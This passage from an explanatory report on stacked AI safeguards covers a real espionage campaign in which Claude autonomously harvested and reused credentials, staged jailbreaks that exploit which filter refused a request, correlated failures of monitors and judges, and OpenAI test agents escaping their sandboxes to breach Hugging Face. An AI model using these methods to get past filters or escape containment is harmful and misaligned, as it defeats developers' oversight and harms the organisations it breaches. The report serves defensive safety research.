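Inside a victim's network, Claude collected credentials from internal services and configuration files and tested them on other systems. Without human direction, it worked out which systems each credential opened and with what privileges. It used the credentials to log in to databases, internal APIs, software repositories and logging systems. At one technology company, it logged in to a database with a stolen credential, extracted more account details and identified the accounts with the most privileges. The hypothetical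 attacker with the backup program's login followed much the same pattern.

Claude also kept organised notes on the services it had discovered and the credentials it had taken, so an operator could resume after an interruption. Anthropic found signs that the group later handed its access to other teams. Written records can let other people use what an attacker gained in an earlier session.

The operators themselves approved the move from reconnaissance to breaking in, the use of stolen credentials to reach other systems, and the final choice of data to take. They also had to check Claude's results, because it sometimes reported credentials that didn't work, and trying one could set off an alarm.

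Anthropic's account describes in detail how Claude used credentials, but the company was investigating its own product and could see only Claude's side of the operation. Anthropic doesn't report how many credentials Claude found or what fraction worked, so the campaign shows that credentials from one breach can enable another, but not how often they do. The 30 targets don't provide a rate either, because the attackers chose them and most of the attempts apparently failed before credentials became relevant.

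Credential theft by AI has continued since then. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) describes a criminal group that did this with a system of several agents. In the summer of 2026, models from four leading developers reached real systems during security tests. In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, Martin (2026) notes that most of them got in by basic means, including reusing exposed credentials.

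### Zero Energy

Stray passwords make it easy for an attacker to move through a network. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had already built a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network, which Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed in April 2026. AISI also wanted to know how models would do against a better-defended network. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) presents the results from its hardest simulated network so far.

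Zero Energy is the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months on it, with help from the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. AISI planted a weak path for the models to find in its earlier simulated networks, but not in this one.

The network is divided into corporate, management and research parts, each a separate Active Directory forest (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*). Active Directory is Microsoft's system for managing accounts. A forest is a self-contained set of accounts with its own administrators, so an administrator's credential from one forest won't necessarily work in another. Administrators use a dedicated workstation for sensitive tasks, which should keep their credentials off ordinary machines like the laptop in the made-up case. Internal traffic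 is signed or encrypted, and software on each machine looks for malicious activity.

The models started with a connection to the network and no credentials for it. Their goal was to recover the scrambled password of the research part's built-in administrator account. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the results:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
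|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

Twelve attempts is a small sample, but a model with a success rate below about 78% would have less than a 5% chance of succeeding in all twelve. AISI's chief executive said the institute had expected the network to hold out for a lot longer.

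According to AISI, the models formed hypotheses, tested them with experiments, combined what they learned on different systems, and built or repaired their own tools. This goes beyond the usual pattern of finding a password and trying it on the next machine. Separating the forests and protecting the administrators' workstation do more to limit the credentials an attacker can pick up than to limit what the attacker can learn.

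Several defences were missing. AISI had switched off the models' own safeguards against hacking. Automated protection was running, but no people or AI systems were watching for intruders or responding to them. The machines lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. AISI also had to turn off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that isolates stored credentials so that someone who takes over a machine can't simply read them, because it was incompatible with the way AISI simulated the computers. Of the missing defences, Credential Guard is the most relevant to lateral movement, because it is designed to limit what an attacker gains from a breach.

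A misconfigured router in the test setup also helped the models. It let them disguise their connections as coming from inside the network, so they could reach protected internal services without first taking over any of the machines on the outside. The test therefore provides little evidence about the outer layer. In effect, it measured how well the inner layers held up against an attacker who already had a position inside the network but no credential.

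The run counts don't measure how much each breach helped with the next. AISI could test this by giving the models a credential at the start of some runs. Because the strongest models succeed every time, it would have to compare time and cost rather than success rates, or use a harder network.

Real networks differ from Zero Energy in ways that could help either attackers or defenders. Most organisations rely on cloud services for logins and security, and many have staff watching for intruders. But Zero Energy is a five-month-old simulation with no real employees, and it lacks the weaknesses that build up in real networks over the years, such as forgotten accounts, old machines, or a support technician's login left on a laptop.

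### What carries over to a chatbot

The filters around a chatbot hold no credentials, so an attacker who beats the input filter gets no password to use on the output filter. The method that the made-up attacker used to get from a laptop to the account server doesn't work here, so Mandiant's percentages can't be used as even rough estimates for chatbot filters.

Within a single exchange, the kill chain describes a chatbot better than it describes a company network, because a request meets the layers in a fixed order and one block is enough to stop it. An attacker who gets through does not stay inside, since the next request starts again at the input filter. The attacker can reuse the wording that worked, but it may fail if the developer has changed the filter.

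Retrying and learning from earlier attempts also apply to attacks on AI safeguards, because neither depends on credentials. Someone who sends a chatbot a hundred versions of a request is retrying, as intruders do when they return to an earlier lead. McKenzie and colleagues learned from blocked attempts when they attacked a layered chatbot, using information about which layer had blocked each one.

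Misplaced trust may carry over as well. The espionage group's claim to be security testers worked partly like a credential, because Claude accepted it as a reason to help. But a system can verify a real credential, and Claude had only the operators' word. UNC3203's messages from a colleague's account also have a parallel wherever one part of an AI system trusts text from another part more than text from a stranger. Network cases can't show how much these forms of trust weaken a later filter.

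Evidence from network intrusions applies with little change to the other two stacks, which confine agents and protect model weights. These stacks consist largely of ordinary networks, logins and servers, so an attacker can move through them as through any other network.

Many chatbots are also becoming agents. A chatbot that can read email or open files for its user needs credentials for those services, and someone who gets past its safeguards may be able to use them. Token Security found that 51% of the outside actions taken by such chatbots relied on credentials written directly into their configuration, but the company sells identity protection for AI agents, and the figure comes from an article in The Hacker News that promotes its research. Attackers have also begun to use the agents on victims' machines. In one 2025 case that Mandiant investigated, a credential-stealing program checked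 whether the infected computer had AI command-line tools and, if so, used them to search for files that might contain more credentials.

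## How can a refusal help an attacker past the next filter?

An attacker who gets past one of a chatbot's filters mostly gains information, such as which layer refused the request. When there are several filters, knowing this can cut the number of tries needed from a million to a few hundred.

### How feedback turns multiplication into addition

Suppose a chatbot has three filters, and each lets through one in 100 versions of a harmful request. If passing one filter doesn't change the chance of passing the others, one version in a million (100 × 100 × 100) gets past all three. An attacker who learns only whether the whole attempt worked needs about a million tries on average.

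Now suppose each refusal shows which filter produced it. The attacker varies one part of the request until the refusals start coming from the second filter, which takes about 100 tries. They then keep that part fixed, vary another part until the refusals come from the third filter, and vary a third part to get past that one. This takes about 300 tries in total, though each filter is as strong as before. Lohn's model of an attacker who only has to beat each defence once gives the same total, with 297 expected failures and three successes.

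Feedback also changes which improvements are worth making. A fourth filter of the same quality multiplies the work by 100 for the attacker without feedback, while making one existing filter ten times stricter multiplies it by only 10. For the attacker with feedback, the fourth filter raises the total from 300 tries to only 400, while the stricter filter raises it to 1,200.

The figure of 300 holds only if the attacker can divide the request into parts that each affect only one filter. The filters must also stay the same during the search and give consistent verdicts, and each refusal must correctly identify the filter that caused it. Finally, the developer must let the attacker continue after hundreds of blocked requests.

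The first assumption is shaky, because a change meant for one filter can spoil the part that worked on another. Suppose that a change that gets past a later filter leaves each earlier solution working only some of the time, and that the attacker discards any change that breaks one. The expected numbers of tries are then:

| Chance that each earlier solution survives | First filter | Second filter | Third filter | Total |
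|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 | 100 | 100 | 300 |
| 50% | 100 | 200 | 400 | 700 |
| 10% | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 11,100 |
| 1% | 100 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,010,100 |

If an earlier solution has only a 1% chance of surviving each change, it survives no more often than a fresh version would pass, so keeping it is useless and the total is again about a million tries. But interference has to be severe to protect the chatbot much. If each change has a 50% chance of ruining each earlier solution, the attacker still needs only 700 tries.

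### The staged-attack study

*STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an attacker could beat a layered chatbot one component at a time. Researchers from AISI and the research group FAR.AI built an open-source pipeline around Qwen3-14B, a mid-sized model whose weights anyone can download. Their best filters used another open model, Gemma 2, with written instructions and a few examples, and outperformed several models that companies had built specifically for filtering. The researchers let the pipeline refuse up to 15% of harmless requests, far more than most commercial services could tolerate.

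The attacks were tested on ClearHarm, a set of requests for help causing severe harm, chosen to have no plausible innocent use. An attack counted as successful only if a separate model gave the answer full marks for being both specific and convincing.

The best ordinary attack, which rewords requests to make them more persuasive, worked on 99% of requests when the model had no filters but never worked against the full pipeline. A staged attack, in which the attacker could tell which component had blocked each request, succeeded on 71%. An attack prepared on a substitute pipeline, with filters based on a different open model, succeeded on 33%.

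The jump from 0% to 71% reflects several advantages, because the ordinary attack wasn't aimed at the filters and didn't change in response to failures. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the jump came from knowing which component blocked a request.

The 33% is also an imperfect measure of an attack without feedback. To save time, the researchers chose the most promising versions by testing them against individual components of the target, which an attacker with no inside access couldn't do. They say testing against the whole pipeline would also work in theory. On the other hand, they used far less computing on this attack, 15 hours on a high-end chip compared with 507 for the staged one. To isolate the value of the feedback, someone would have to run the same attack with and without it, using the same amount of computing each time.

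The 71% success rate is for the best of four finished versions of the attack. Success varied between the versions, even though each had done well against the separate components. The researchers also tried up to 40 rewordings of each request and counted a success if any worked, so a single message would succeed less often.

Interference seems to have caused most of the drop from 99% to 71%. The text that got requests past the filters sometimes made the model's answers less helpful or took them off topic. The best version did nearly as well with the filters as without them, so the filters themselves blocked little. They still gave partial protection, because the text needed to get past them made the attack on the model less effective.

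The output filter in the researchers' test pipeline checked whole answers, while many commercial services check an answer as the model writes it, so that users don't have to wait. McKenzie and colleagues expect that their transferred attack would have failed against such a filter. But these services may show the start of a harmful answer before the filter stops it, and an attacker might piece together several of these fragments.

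The researchers also attacked two commercial systems component by component, using a similar but not identical procedure. They got harmful answers to 79 of 100 questions about biological weapons from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and found a way past the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5. In both systems, an attacker could work out which layer had blocked a request. Both companies acknowledged that the answers were harmful and fixed some of the weaknesses. These results are better evidence about deployed systems than the 71% result, but they don't show how much the feedback contributed either.

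### Making refusals look alike

One remedy is to make every refusal look the same. McKenzie and colleagues suggest having the main model write the refusal even when a filter triggered it. An attacker would then learn that the request had failed, but not which safeguard had stopped it.

The timing of a refusal can reveal which layer blocked the request, even if the wording doesn't. An input filter can block a request before the model has written anything, while an output filter needs at least part of an answer to examine. The researchers therefore recommend running every stage even after an earlier one has blocked the request. They acknowledge that hiding everything is hard in practice, and cite timing attacks on encryption as a precedent.

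In a simple pipeline, running every stage on every request takes little extra computing, because harmless requests already go through all the stages and only blocked ones add to the work. People who send blocked requests wait longer for their refusals, and the developer pays to generate some harmful answers that nobody will see.

Running every filter on every request adds much more computing if the developer normally saves money by sending only suspicious requests to an expensive filter. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind at Anthropic. One classifier checks every exchange and sends about 10% of them to a second classifier that uses roughly three times as much computing. If the first check uses one unit, the average exchange uses 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.3 units. Running both classifiers on everything would use 4 units, about three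 times as much. A fixed delay could hide the difference in response time without the extra computing, but all users would have to wait.

Anthropic also changed what its classifiers read. Its earlier system had one classifier for requests and another for answers, and attackers could exploit the answer classifier's inability to see the request. The replacement reads each answer together with the request that led to it. That should make interference more likely, because an attacker disguising the answer must now consider how it looks beside the request.

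McKenzie and colleagues deliberately avoided having a second filter in their pipeline read the same text as the input filter. They worried that text that got past the first filter would also get past the second. Having both filters read the same text may give them a shared weakness, but it also makes it harder for an attacker to defeat them separately.

Cunningham and colleagues found only weak evidence for reading the two together. Paid testers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts on the old system and two in 226,000 attempts on the new one, which is less than half the rate. But if the systems were equally strong and each discovery were independent, a split at least this favourable to the new one would occur about a quarter of the time. The new system also needed about 50% more computing power to run, so Anthropic later added the first check, which needs little.

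### Keeping the filters private

Uniform refusals don't protect against an attack that someone has already practised on a copy of the filter or on a similar one. McKenzie and colleagues therefore advise developers not to release their filters or closely related ones, or offer them as separate moderation services. This precaution would fail if an attacker stole the filter.

Secrecy alone may not be enough, though. The attack still transferred 33% of the time when the substitute and the target used different instructions and models from different companies. A private filter that resembles public ones may be nearly as vulnerable as a published one. The researchers recommend also making the filter different from public ones, by training it on private data or building it from an unreleased model.

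Keeping filters secret hurts smaller developers, who rely on published ones because they can't afford to build their own, and outside researchers, who find it harder to test a filter they can't run. McKenzie and colleagues needed published models to build their pipeline.

### When the attacker learns only yes or no

An attacker who can't tell which layer blocked a request still learns whether the request worked. In *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, AISI researchers Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues (2026) showed that an automated search could beat a classifier from Anthropic and another from OpenAI using only whether the classifier flagged each attempt. The search took about 660,000 attempts on Anthropic's classifier and 800,000 on OpenAI's, but cost only $330 and $210 respectively.

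The result shows that an attacker can make a lot of progress with very little information per attempt if the developer allows enough attempts. It doesn't quite show that uniform refusals fail, because the researchers got past the models' own refusals by other means and aimed the search at one classifier, so they generally knew what a block meant. The search would presumably be harder if the attacker couldn't tell a classifier's block from the model's own refusal.

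On ordinary accounts, the developer probably wouldn't let the search continue. It set off many flags, and the researchers had accounts that the companies had exempted from bans. The researchers recommend looking for patterns across many requests as well as judging each one.

Limits on attempts are more effective when refusals reveal less. Suppose a developer bans an account after 50 blocked requests. In the three-filter example, an attacker with feedback would need about six accounts, while one without it would need about 20,000. The attack prepared on a substitute is harder to catch with such a ban, because it needed at most 40 tries per harmful question on the target.

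### What honest users need to know

Filters also block people who mean no harm, and those people need to know what went wrong. In a trial, Anthropic's newer classifiers flagged 0.05% of ordinary traffic, compared with 0.38% for an earlier version, but that is still 500 exchanges in every million. OpenAI warns developers that it may occasionally flag legitimate security research or defensive work.

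In a post on OpenAI's forum, *Improving transparency around automated Cyber Abuse enforcement*, a developer building ordinary business software describes receiving a warning that didn't identify the prompt that triggered it, the rule involved or what to avoid in future. The developer didn't know how to continue. Such software routinely includes logins, backups and account management, which can look suspicious to a filter.

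A developer could tell users why the system refused a request, which is mostly what honest users want to know, without identifying the layer that refused it. This would withhold the information an attacker wants. For this to work, every layer would have to give reasons in the same form. If only the classifiers gave reasons, even a vague one would reveal that a classifier had refused the request.

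As of November 2026, Anthropic's service still marks which kind of safeguard responded, more than a year after the researchers recommended making refusals look alike. *Handle streaming refusals*, part of Anthropic's developer documentation, lists different formats for classifier refusals, failed input checks and refusals by the model itself. A classifier refusal also comes with a policy category and an explanation.

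Applications built on Claude need to detect a refusal automatically so they can clear the conversation or show the user a helpful message. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* says developers can usually get a response by sending the refused request to another Claude model, which their software can do only if it recognises the refusal. Uniform refusals would make this harder. Anthropic may have decided that the benefit to customers outweighs the help to attackers, but its documentation doesn't discuss the trade-off.

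According to OpenAI's help page for GPT-5.6, users may see a notice that a request needs additional safety checks and will take longer. If the answer fails the check, the user sees a message that the content can't be shown. An attacker could infer from either the notice or the delay that a request had reached the additional check.

However, if an account sends many risky requests, OpenAI may temporarily run the additional checks on all of that account's requests to GPT-5.6 Sol and another model, including requests that have nothing to do with hacking or biology. An attacker can then learn much less from the delay about any particular request. This is close to the advice to run every stage, but OpenAI does it only for suspicious accounts, so most honest users don't have to wait.

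### Tests on commercial systems in 2026

Safeguards on some commercial models have become much stronger since the staged-attack study. For *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), Timm, Struppek and colleagues tested leading models in June and July 2026 with 1,500 combinations of mostly public jailbreak techniques. They chose 1,000 at random, and an experienced tester chose the other 500. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five areas, such as biological weapons or hacking.

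| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by the tester |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

The tester's experience made a large difference on the weaker models. On Grok 4.5, for instance, 77% of the combinations the tester chose worked, compared with about 6% of the random ones. The tester had gained this experience from earlier attacks, not from refusals during this test, but it saved effort in a similar way by ruling out poor attempts in advance.

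Timm and colleagues think the strongest safeguards result from more than a year of work on layered defences at Anthropic and OpenAI. The zero success rates are encouraging, but even when none of 1,000 random combinations works, the true share that would work could be as high as about three in 1,000.

The tests also left out attacks that adapt to the target's answers, because these need a long and costly search against the live service. The zeros therefore apply only to attackers who don't use a refusal to adjust their next attempt. Timm and colleagues note that adaptive attacks can be especially effective against the strongest systems.

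## Do stacked AI safeguards fail independently when measured?

Engineers had reason to doubt that backup systems fail independently long before chatbots had filters. By the 1980s, some aircraft and railway controls ran two programs written by separate teams on the same inputs and compared the results. The designers expected the teams to make different mistakes, so that both programs would rarely be wrong at once.

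### Twenty-seven programs, one specification

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested that expectation. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, without discussing the work with each other. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on the same million randomly generated tests.

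Six of the programs never failed, and all but four were right more than 99.9% of the time. Given their individual failure rates, two or more programs should have failed on the same test about 126 times if their failures were independent. This happened 1,255 times, and eight programs failed together on two of the tests.

Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which works in exact arithmetic but can fail when a computer rounds the numbers. Copying probably doesn't explain the shared mistakes, because every common fault in the first analysis appeared at both universities.

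The experiment covered one small program, and Knight and Leveson said that the result might not extend to others. They concluded that running several versions may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that it is useless. Supporters of the method objected anyway, and the two researchers responded with *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, which accused them of misdescribing the work. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) repeats the experiment with AI agents that write in Pascal, Python and Rust, and *Builder, Defender, Breaker* reports that two replications of this kind in 2026 found substantial common failures.

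### Why difficulty is enough

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained how programs could fail together even if their authors never influenced each other. Some inputs are simply harder than others. Let θ(x) be the share of all the programmers who might take on the job whose programs would fail on input x. A program picked at random fails with probability E[θ], the average of θ over the inputs. Two programs picked separately both fail on x with probability θ(x)², so the chance that they fail together is

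E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The first term is what multiplication predicts. The second is the variance of θ, which measures how much difficulty varies from input to input. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard.

Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins. Under one condition each coin lands tails 40% of the time, and under another 60%. If the conditions are equally common, each coin lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails 26% of the time instead of the 25% expected if they were independent.

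The excess is tiny for coins but can be huge for reliable programs. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's invented examples, a program fails on about two inputs in 10,000, and no input causes failures in more than a tenth of the programmers' versions. Two such programs would fail together about 145 times as often as they would if their failures were independent, because most inputs cause no failures and the few hard ones account for them all.

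The same formula applies to two filters drawn from the same pool of designs. If their designs differ enough, what is hard for one may be easy for the other. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* credits later work by Littlewood and Miller with showing that deliberately different methods can, in principle, make joint failures even rarer than independence would.

Safety engineers often use a simpler correction, the beta factor. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) defines it as the probability that a common cause of one channel's failure makes the other channels fail too. Suppose two sensors each fail 1% of the time, and a tenth of those failures come from something that disables both, such as a power cut. Then the common cause alone makes both fail 0.1% of the time, ten times the 0.01% that multiplying the two failure rates gives. Beta is hard to estimate, and for AI safeguards there was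 little to base an estimate on until researchers started measuring joint failures directly.

### Fixed rules and AI judges

Yang measured this for safeguards that check each action an AI agent proposes, such as deleting a database, before it runs. One layer was a set of 174 fixed rules that look for suspicious patterns in the action's text. The other four were chat models acting as judges, three from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. All five layers rated the same 1,119 actions, 560 of which were dangerous enough to block.

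| Pair of layers | Missed by each alone | Predicted joint misses | Actual joint misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and one AI judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 of 560) |
| Two AI judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 of 560) |

Multiplication worked almost perfectly for the first pair and was off by a factor of nearly five for the second.

To compare stacks of different sizes, Yang converts the joint miss rate into a number of "multiplication-equivalent layers". This is the number of independent layers, each about as good as the ones in the stack, that would miss the same share of dangerous actions. For the two judges, the task is to find which power of 0.105 equals 0.052:

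ln 0.052 ÷ ln 0.105 ≈ 1.3

So the two judges are equivalent to about 1.3 independent ones. The rules and the judge are equivalent to about 2 independent layers, calculated with the geometric mean of their miss rates, √(0.134 × 0.105) ≈ 0.119. All four judges together are equivalent to fewer than two independent layers.

The measure says nothing about quality. Two layers that each miss 90% of attacks, independently, also score 2.

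Using judges from different companies didn't help much. Yang paired a judge from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with OpenAI's. On the stricter way of counting misses, the pair was worth 1.26 layers, about the same as two judges from Anthropic. Combining judges with rules did help. Rules match patterns and judges interpret meaning, so an action that gets past one won't necessarily get past the other.

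A layer's own accuracy also turned out to be a poor guide to what it adds to the stack. Yang extended the rules to cover cloud services, which cut their miss rate by at least a fifth. But the new rules caught none of the dangerous actions that had got past any group of three judges, so the stack missed as many as before.

Some of the results depend on what counts as a miss. Besides allowing or blocking an action, a layer could send it to a person for review, and OpenAI's judge did this for 47 of the 560 dangerous actions. That judge missed 1.4% of the dangerous actions if review counts as a catch, as it does in the table above, and 9.8% if it counts as a miss. The right choice depends on whether someone is available to do the review. Five of Yang's conclusions changed with the definition, but the gap between the two kinds of pair remained. It also remained when Yang reran the Anthropic judges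 with fixed model versions.

### How far the rules' independence goes

The close match for the rules and the judge rests on only seven joint misses. With so few, the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere from 0.5% to 2.6%, and the upper figure is nearly twice the prediction. Yang formally tested whether the rules and the judges were close to independent, but the test did not establish that they were. Yang could conclude only that no dependence had been detected.

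The test cases came from the same project as the rules. When a case in the largest set exposed a gap, the project's developers added rules and kept the case in the set. The rules missed about 6% of the dangerous actions in that set, but 52.9% in a set about cloud services and identity systems, which the standard rules don't target. A layer with that higher miss rate would let through about half of what another safeguard missed, even if the two failed independently.

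Yang also tested the layers on a collection of risky computer commands from another research team. Every layer missed most of them, and the pairs that combined rules with a judge were only about halfway from complete dependence to independence. Much of the overlap in what they missed seemed to come from how hard the commands were to catch.

None of these tests included an attacker who adapted to the safeguards. An attacker who knows the rules can write a dangerous action that matches none of them, leaving only the judges to stop it. Yang states that a score near 2 offers no assurance against an attacker who looks for actions that both layers miss.

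### Seven safeguards against adaptive attackers

Alotaibi and Ahmed did use attackers who adapt. They put seven safeguards around each of two open models from 2023, Vicuna-7B and the more cautious Llama-2-7b-chat:

- two filters that look for odd or improbable text
- a guard model, which is a separate classifier that reads both the request and the answer
- two probes, which look for signs of harm in the model's internal activity
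- an added instruction that encourages the model to refuse
- a method that sends several scrambled copies of a request and takes a vote on the answers

People use "failing together" for three different quantities. The first is how often the same harmful requests get past two safeguards when the attacker can write a new prompt for each safeguard. The second is how often both safeguards fail on the same prompt, which the correlation formula for two layers requires. The third is how often an attacker beats the full stack, and neither of the first two determines it.

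For the first quantity, they attacked each safeguard separately with the same 100 harmful requests, using an automated search that put different combinations of ready-made sentences in front of each request. On Vicuna, the correlations between pairs of safeguards, excluding the guard model, ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. Correlations this high would normally be a sign of a serious shared weakness.

But the researchers also ran the attack several times with no safeguard at all. The successes in any two of those runs had an average correlation of 0.620, ranging from 0.564 to 0.658 depending on which runs they compared. No pair of safeguards exceeded that average by more than 0.026, so no pair was distinguishable from an attack succeeding twice on the same easy requests. Differences in difficulty between requests accounted for 71% or 83% of the correlation, depending on the method. The safeguards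 didn't fail independently, but the researchers found no evidence that any two failed together because of how they worked.

The second quantity can mislead even more. On 800 shared prompts, one of the text filters and one of the probes had a correlation of exactly 1 because neither blocked any prompts, so both counted as failing whenever the model answered. That correlation doesn't show that they have the same flaw. The same filter blocked every prompt in a different attack, which added a string of nonsense to the request.

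### The guard model and the second attacker

The automated search got harmful answers from Vicuna 74% of the time when the model had no protection. The guard model cut this to 3%, while most of the other safeguards made no clear difference.

Alotaibi and Ahmed then tested a different attacker, a language model that read Vicuna's replies and rewrote its own prompts. It typically tried 24 prompts per request, compared with 720 for the search. It did much worse than the search in nearly every case, but it did better against the guard model, succeeding 19% of the time. It succeeded only 22% of the time with no safeguard, so the guard made little difference to this attacker.

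According to the researchers, the guard recognised the search's stock sentences as an attempted jailbreak. The language model instead reworded the request itself until it looked harmless. A developer who had tested only the first attack would have thought the guard nearly impenetrable. Alotaibi and Ahmed conclude that a safeguard's strength can't be stated without also naming the attacker and the model it protects.

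### The assembled stack

On Vicuna, the automated search got past all seven safeguards together 2% of the time and past the guard model alone 3% of the time. That difference is too small to show whether the other six safeguards contributed anything. On Llama 2, none of 300 attempts succeeded.

The comparison is more informative with the guard removed. On Vicuna, the attacker beat the remaining six layers together 57% of the time and the strongest of them alone 65% of the time. If the layers failed independently, multiplying the six separate success rates would give the attacker about a 14% chance of beating them all.

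Multiplication fails so badly here partly because about a quarter of attacks fail even with no safeguard. Attacks therefore succeed 74% of the time against a layer that does nothing, so the layer appears to stop a quarter of them. Multiplying the rates for six such layers gives an attacker success rate of 16%, when the actual rate would still be 74%.

Alotaibi and Ahmed get a better prediction, 47%, from the share of requests on which the attacker beat each of the six layers in a separate run. This is still ten percentage points too low, which they attribute to the layers interacting when combined.

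Luck could explain much of it, though. If two runs with no safeguard each succeeded on 74% of requests, with the measured correlation of 0.620, both would succeed on only about 67% of requests. That seven-point gap would appear without any layers to interact, and the gaps for the four pairs of safeguards the researchers attacked were seven to nine points. Bad luck is even more likely to exclude a request when only those that succeeded in six separate runs are counted.

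Interaction between layers is much clearer on harmless requests, where no search is involved. When the seven layers were tested separately on 100 harmless requests, 60 of the requests were refused by at least one layer. The full stack refused 83, including 23 that no layer had refused alone. Two of the layers add an instruction or scramble the request, which can affect both the model's answer and the layers that run afterwards. Layers can therefore change each other's error rates even when nobody is attacking. On a separate sample of 400 harmless requests, the stack refused all but two.

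These were weak models by the standards of 2026, and the method works worst on strong ones. The automated search succeeded against the unprotected Llama 2 on only about 15% of requests, and the correlation between runs there ranged from 0.17 to 0.50, which is too unstable for any comparison. Alotaibi and Ahmed say that measuring safeguards that rarely fail is an open problem, and developers most want to know about those safeguards.

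### Overlaps between alignment techniques

The safeguards in these experiments surround a finished model. The seven techniques in Dung and Mai's theoretical comparison are meant to make the model itself safe:

- training on human ratings of the model's answers
- training on another AI's ratings
- weak-to-strong training, in which a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model
- debate, in which two AIs argue in front of a human judge
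- representation engineering, which changes how a model represents concepts such as honesty internally
- Scientist AI, a proposed system that explains and predicts but doesn't pursue goals
- iterated amplification, in which a person splits hard tasks into parts for weaker AIs and uses the results to train a stronger one

Their scoring, rearranged by the conditions that could make a technique fail, looks like this:

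| Condition | Techniques it could defeat | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Good behaviour in training doesn't carry over safely to new situations | All except Scientist AI | – |
| AI capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly | Human ratings, AI ratings, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Models learn early on to fake good behaviour | Human ratings, AI ratings, weak-to-strong, representation engineering | – |
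| Training on a narrow bad task makes a model behave badly in general | Human ratings, AI ratings, weak-to-strong, debate | – |
| Checking work is about as hard as doing it | Human ratings, AI ratings, weak-to-strong, debate | – |
| AI systems collude | AI ratings, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Developers can't or won't bear the cost of safety | Scientist AI, iterated amplification | Debate |

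Human ratings, AI ratings and weak-to-strong training, the three techniques that are easiest to add to current models, overlap the most. They share five of the seven failure conditions, largely because they all rely on the same basic training process. Using all three would therefore add much less protection than three independent safeguards would. Debate and representation engineering share only one condition in the table, so Dung and Mai recommend studying whether developers can combine them.

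The scoring gives a technique the same mark whether a condition would weaken it slightly or ruin it, and it assigns no probability to any condition. Without severities and probabilities, nobody can turn the overlaps into a correlation. Sharing one likely condition could matter more than sharing three unlikely ones. The scoring also counts cost as a failure condition, but a layer that developers never install because it is too expensive is different from one that an AI defeats.

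The paper's text and table also disagree in places. According to the table, iterated amplification is not prone to faked good behaviour or collusion, but the text says it may be prone to both. The table leaves open whether extreme capabilities would defeat Scientist AI, while the text lists them as a failure mode. One passage describes unsafe carry-over from training as a key failure mode of representation engineering, but another says the technique is not subject to it. This last disagreement affects one of the main recommendations, because unsafe carry-over is the only failure mode that representation engineering and debate share in the table.

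Dung and Mai describe their scoring as highly exploratory and expect it to change with later evidence. They also leave out monitoring and safety testing, so the table can't show whether a filter or a sandbox would fail along with the model it surrounds.

### Failing together without helping the attacker

None of these studies was designed to measure whether breaching one safeguard helps an attacker breach the next. Yang's layers all received the same text and passed nothing to one another, so breaching one gave an attacker nothing to use against the next. The correlation between two judges shows that they miss the same actions, not that fooling one made the other easier to fool. Even a correlation of zero in such a test would not rule out a stray credential behind the first layer, because no attacker got to look there.

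Alotaibi and Ahmed came closest to testing this when they took prompts that an automated search had tuned against one safeguard and tried them on the others. The guard model let through 0% to 2% of the prompts tuned against each of the other six safeguards, and 1% of prompts tuned against none. Tuning prompts against the other safeguards therefore gave this attacker no visible advantage against the guard model, although the figures come from a single run with 100 prompts per safeguard.

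A reusable prompt is only one thing an attacker might gain from breaking a safeguard. The researchers didn't test what would happen if the attacker also learned which layer had blocked a request, as in the staged attack by McKenzie and colleagues. They started the automated search against each safeguard with prompts from its run against the unprotected model, but didn't repeat the searches without those prompts, so how much the prompts helped is unknown.

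## What happened when OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face?

In July 2026, AI agents in one of OpenAI's internal tests escaped from their sandboxes and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They did this largely by using credentials and access they had picked up along the way. In the experiments on stacked safeguards, by contrast, attackers had almost nothing to find behind a broken layer.

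### The test and the package server

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking exercises. In each one, an agent must attack a program through a specified flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI wanted to measure its models' maximum ability, so it had switched off the classifiers that normally block hacking. It relied on the sandboxes to contain the agents.

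The sandboxes had no direct connection to the internet, but agents often need to install software. OpenAI therefore let every sandbox reach a shared package server, which ran a product called Artifactory and fetched software from the internet for the agents.

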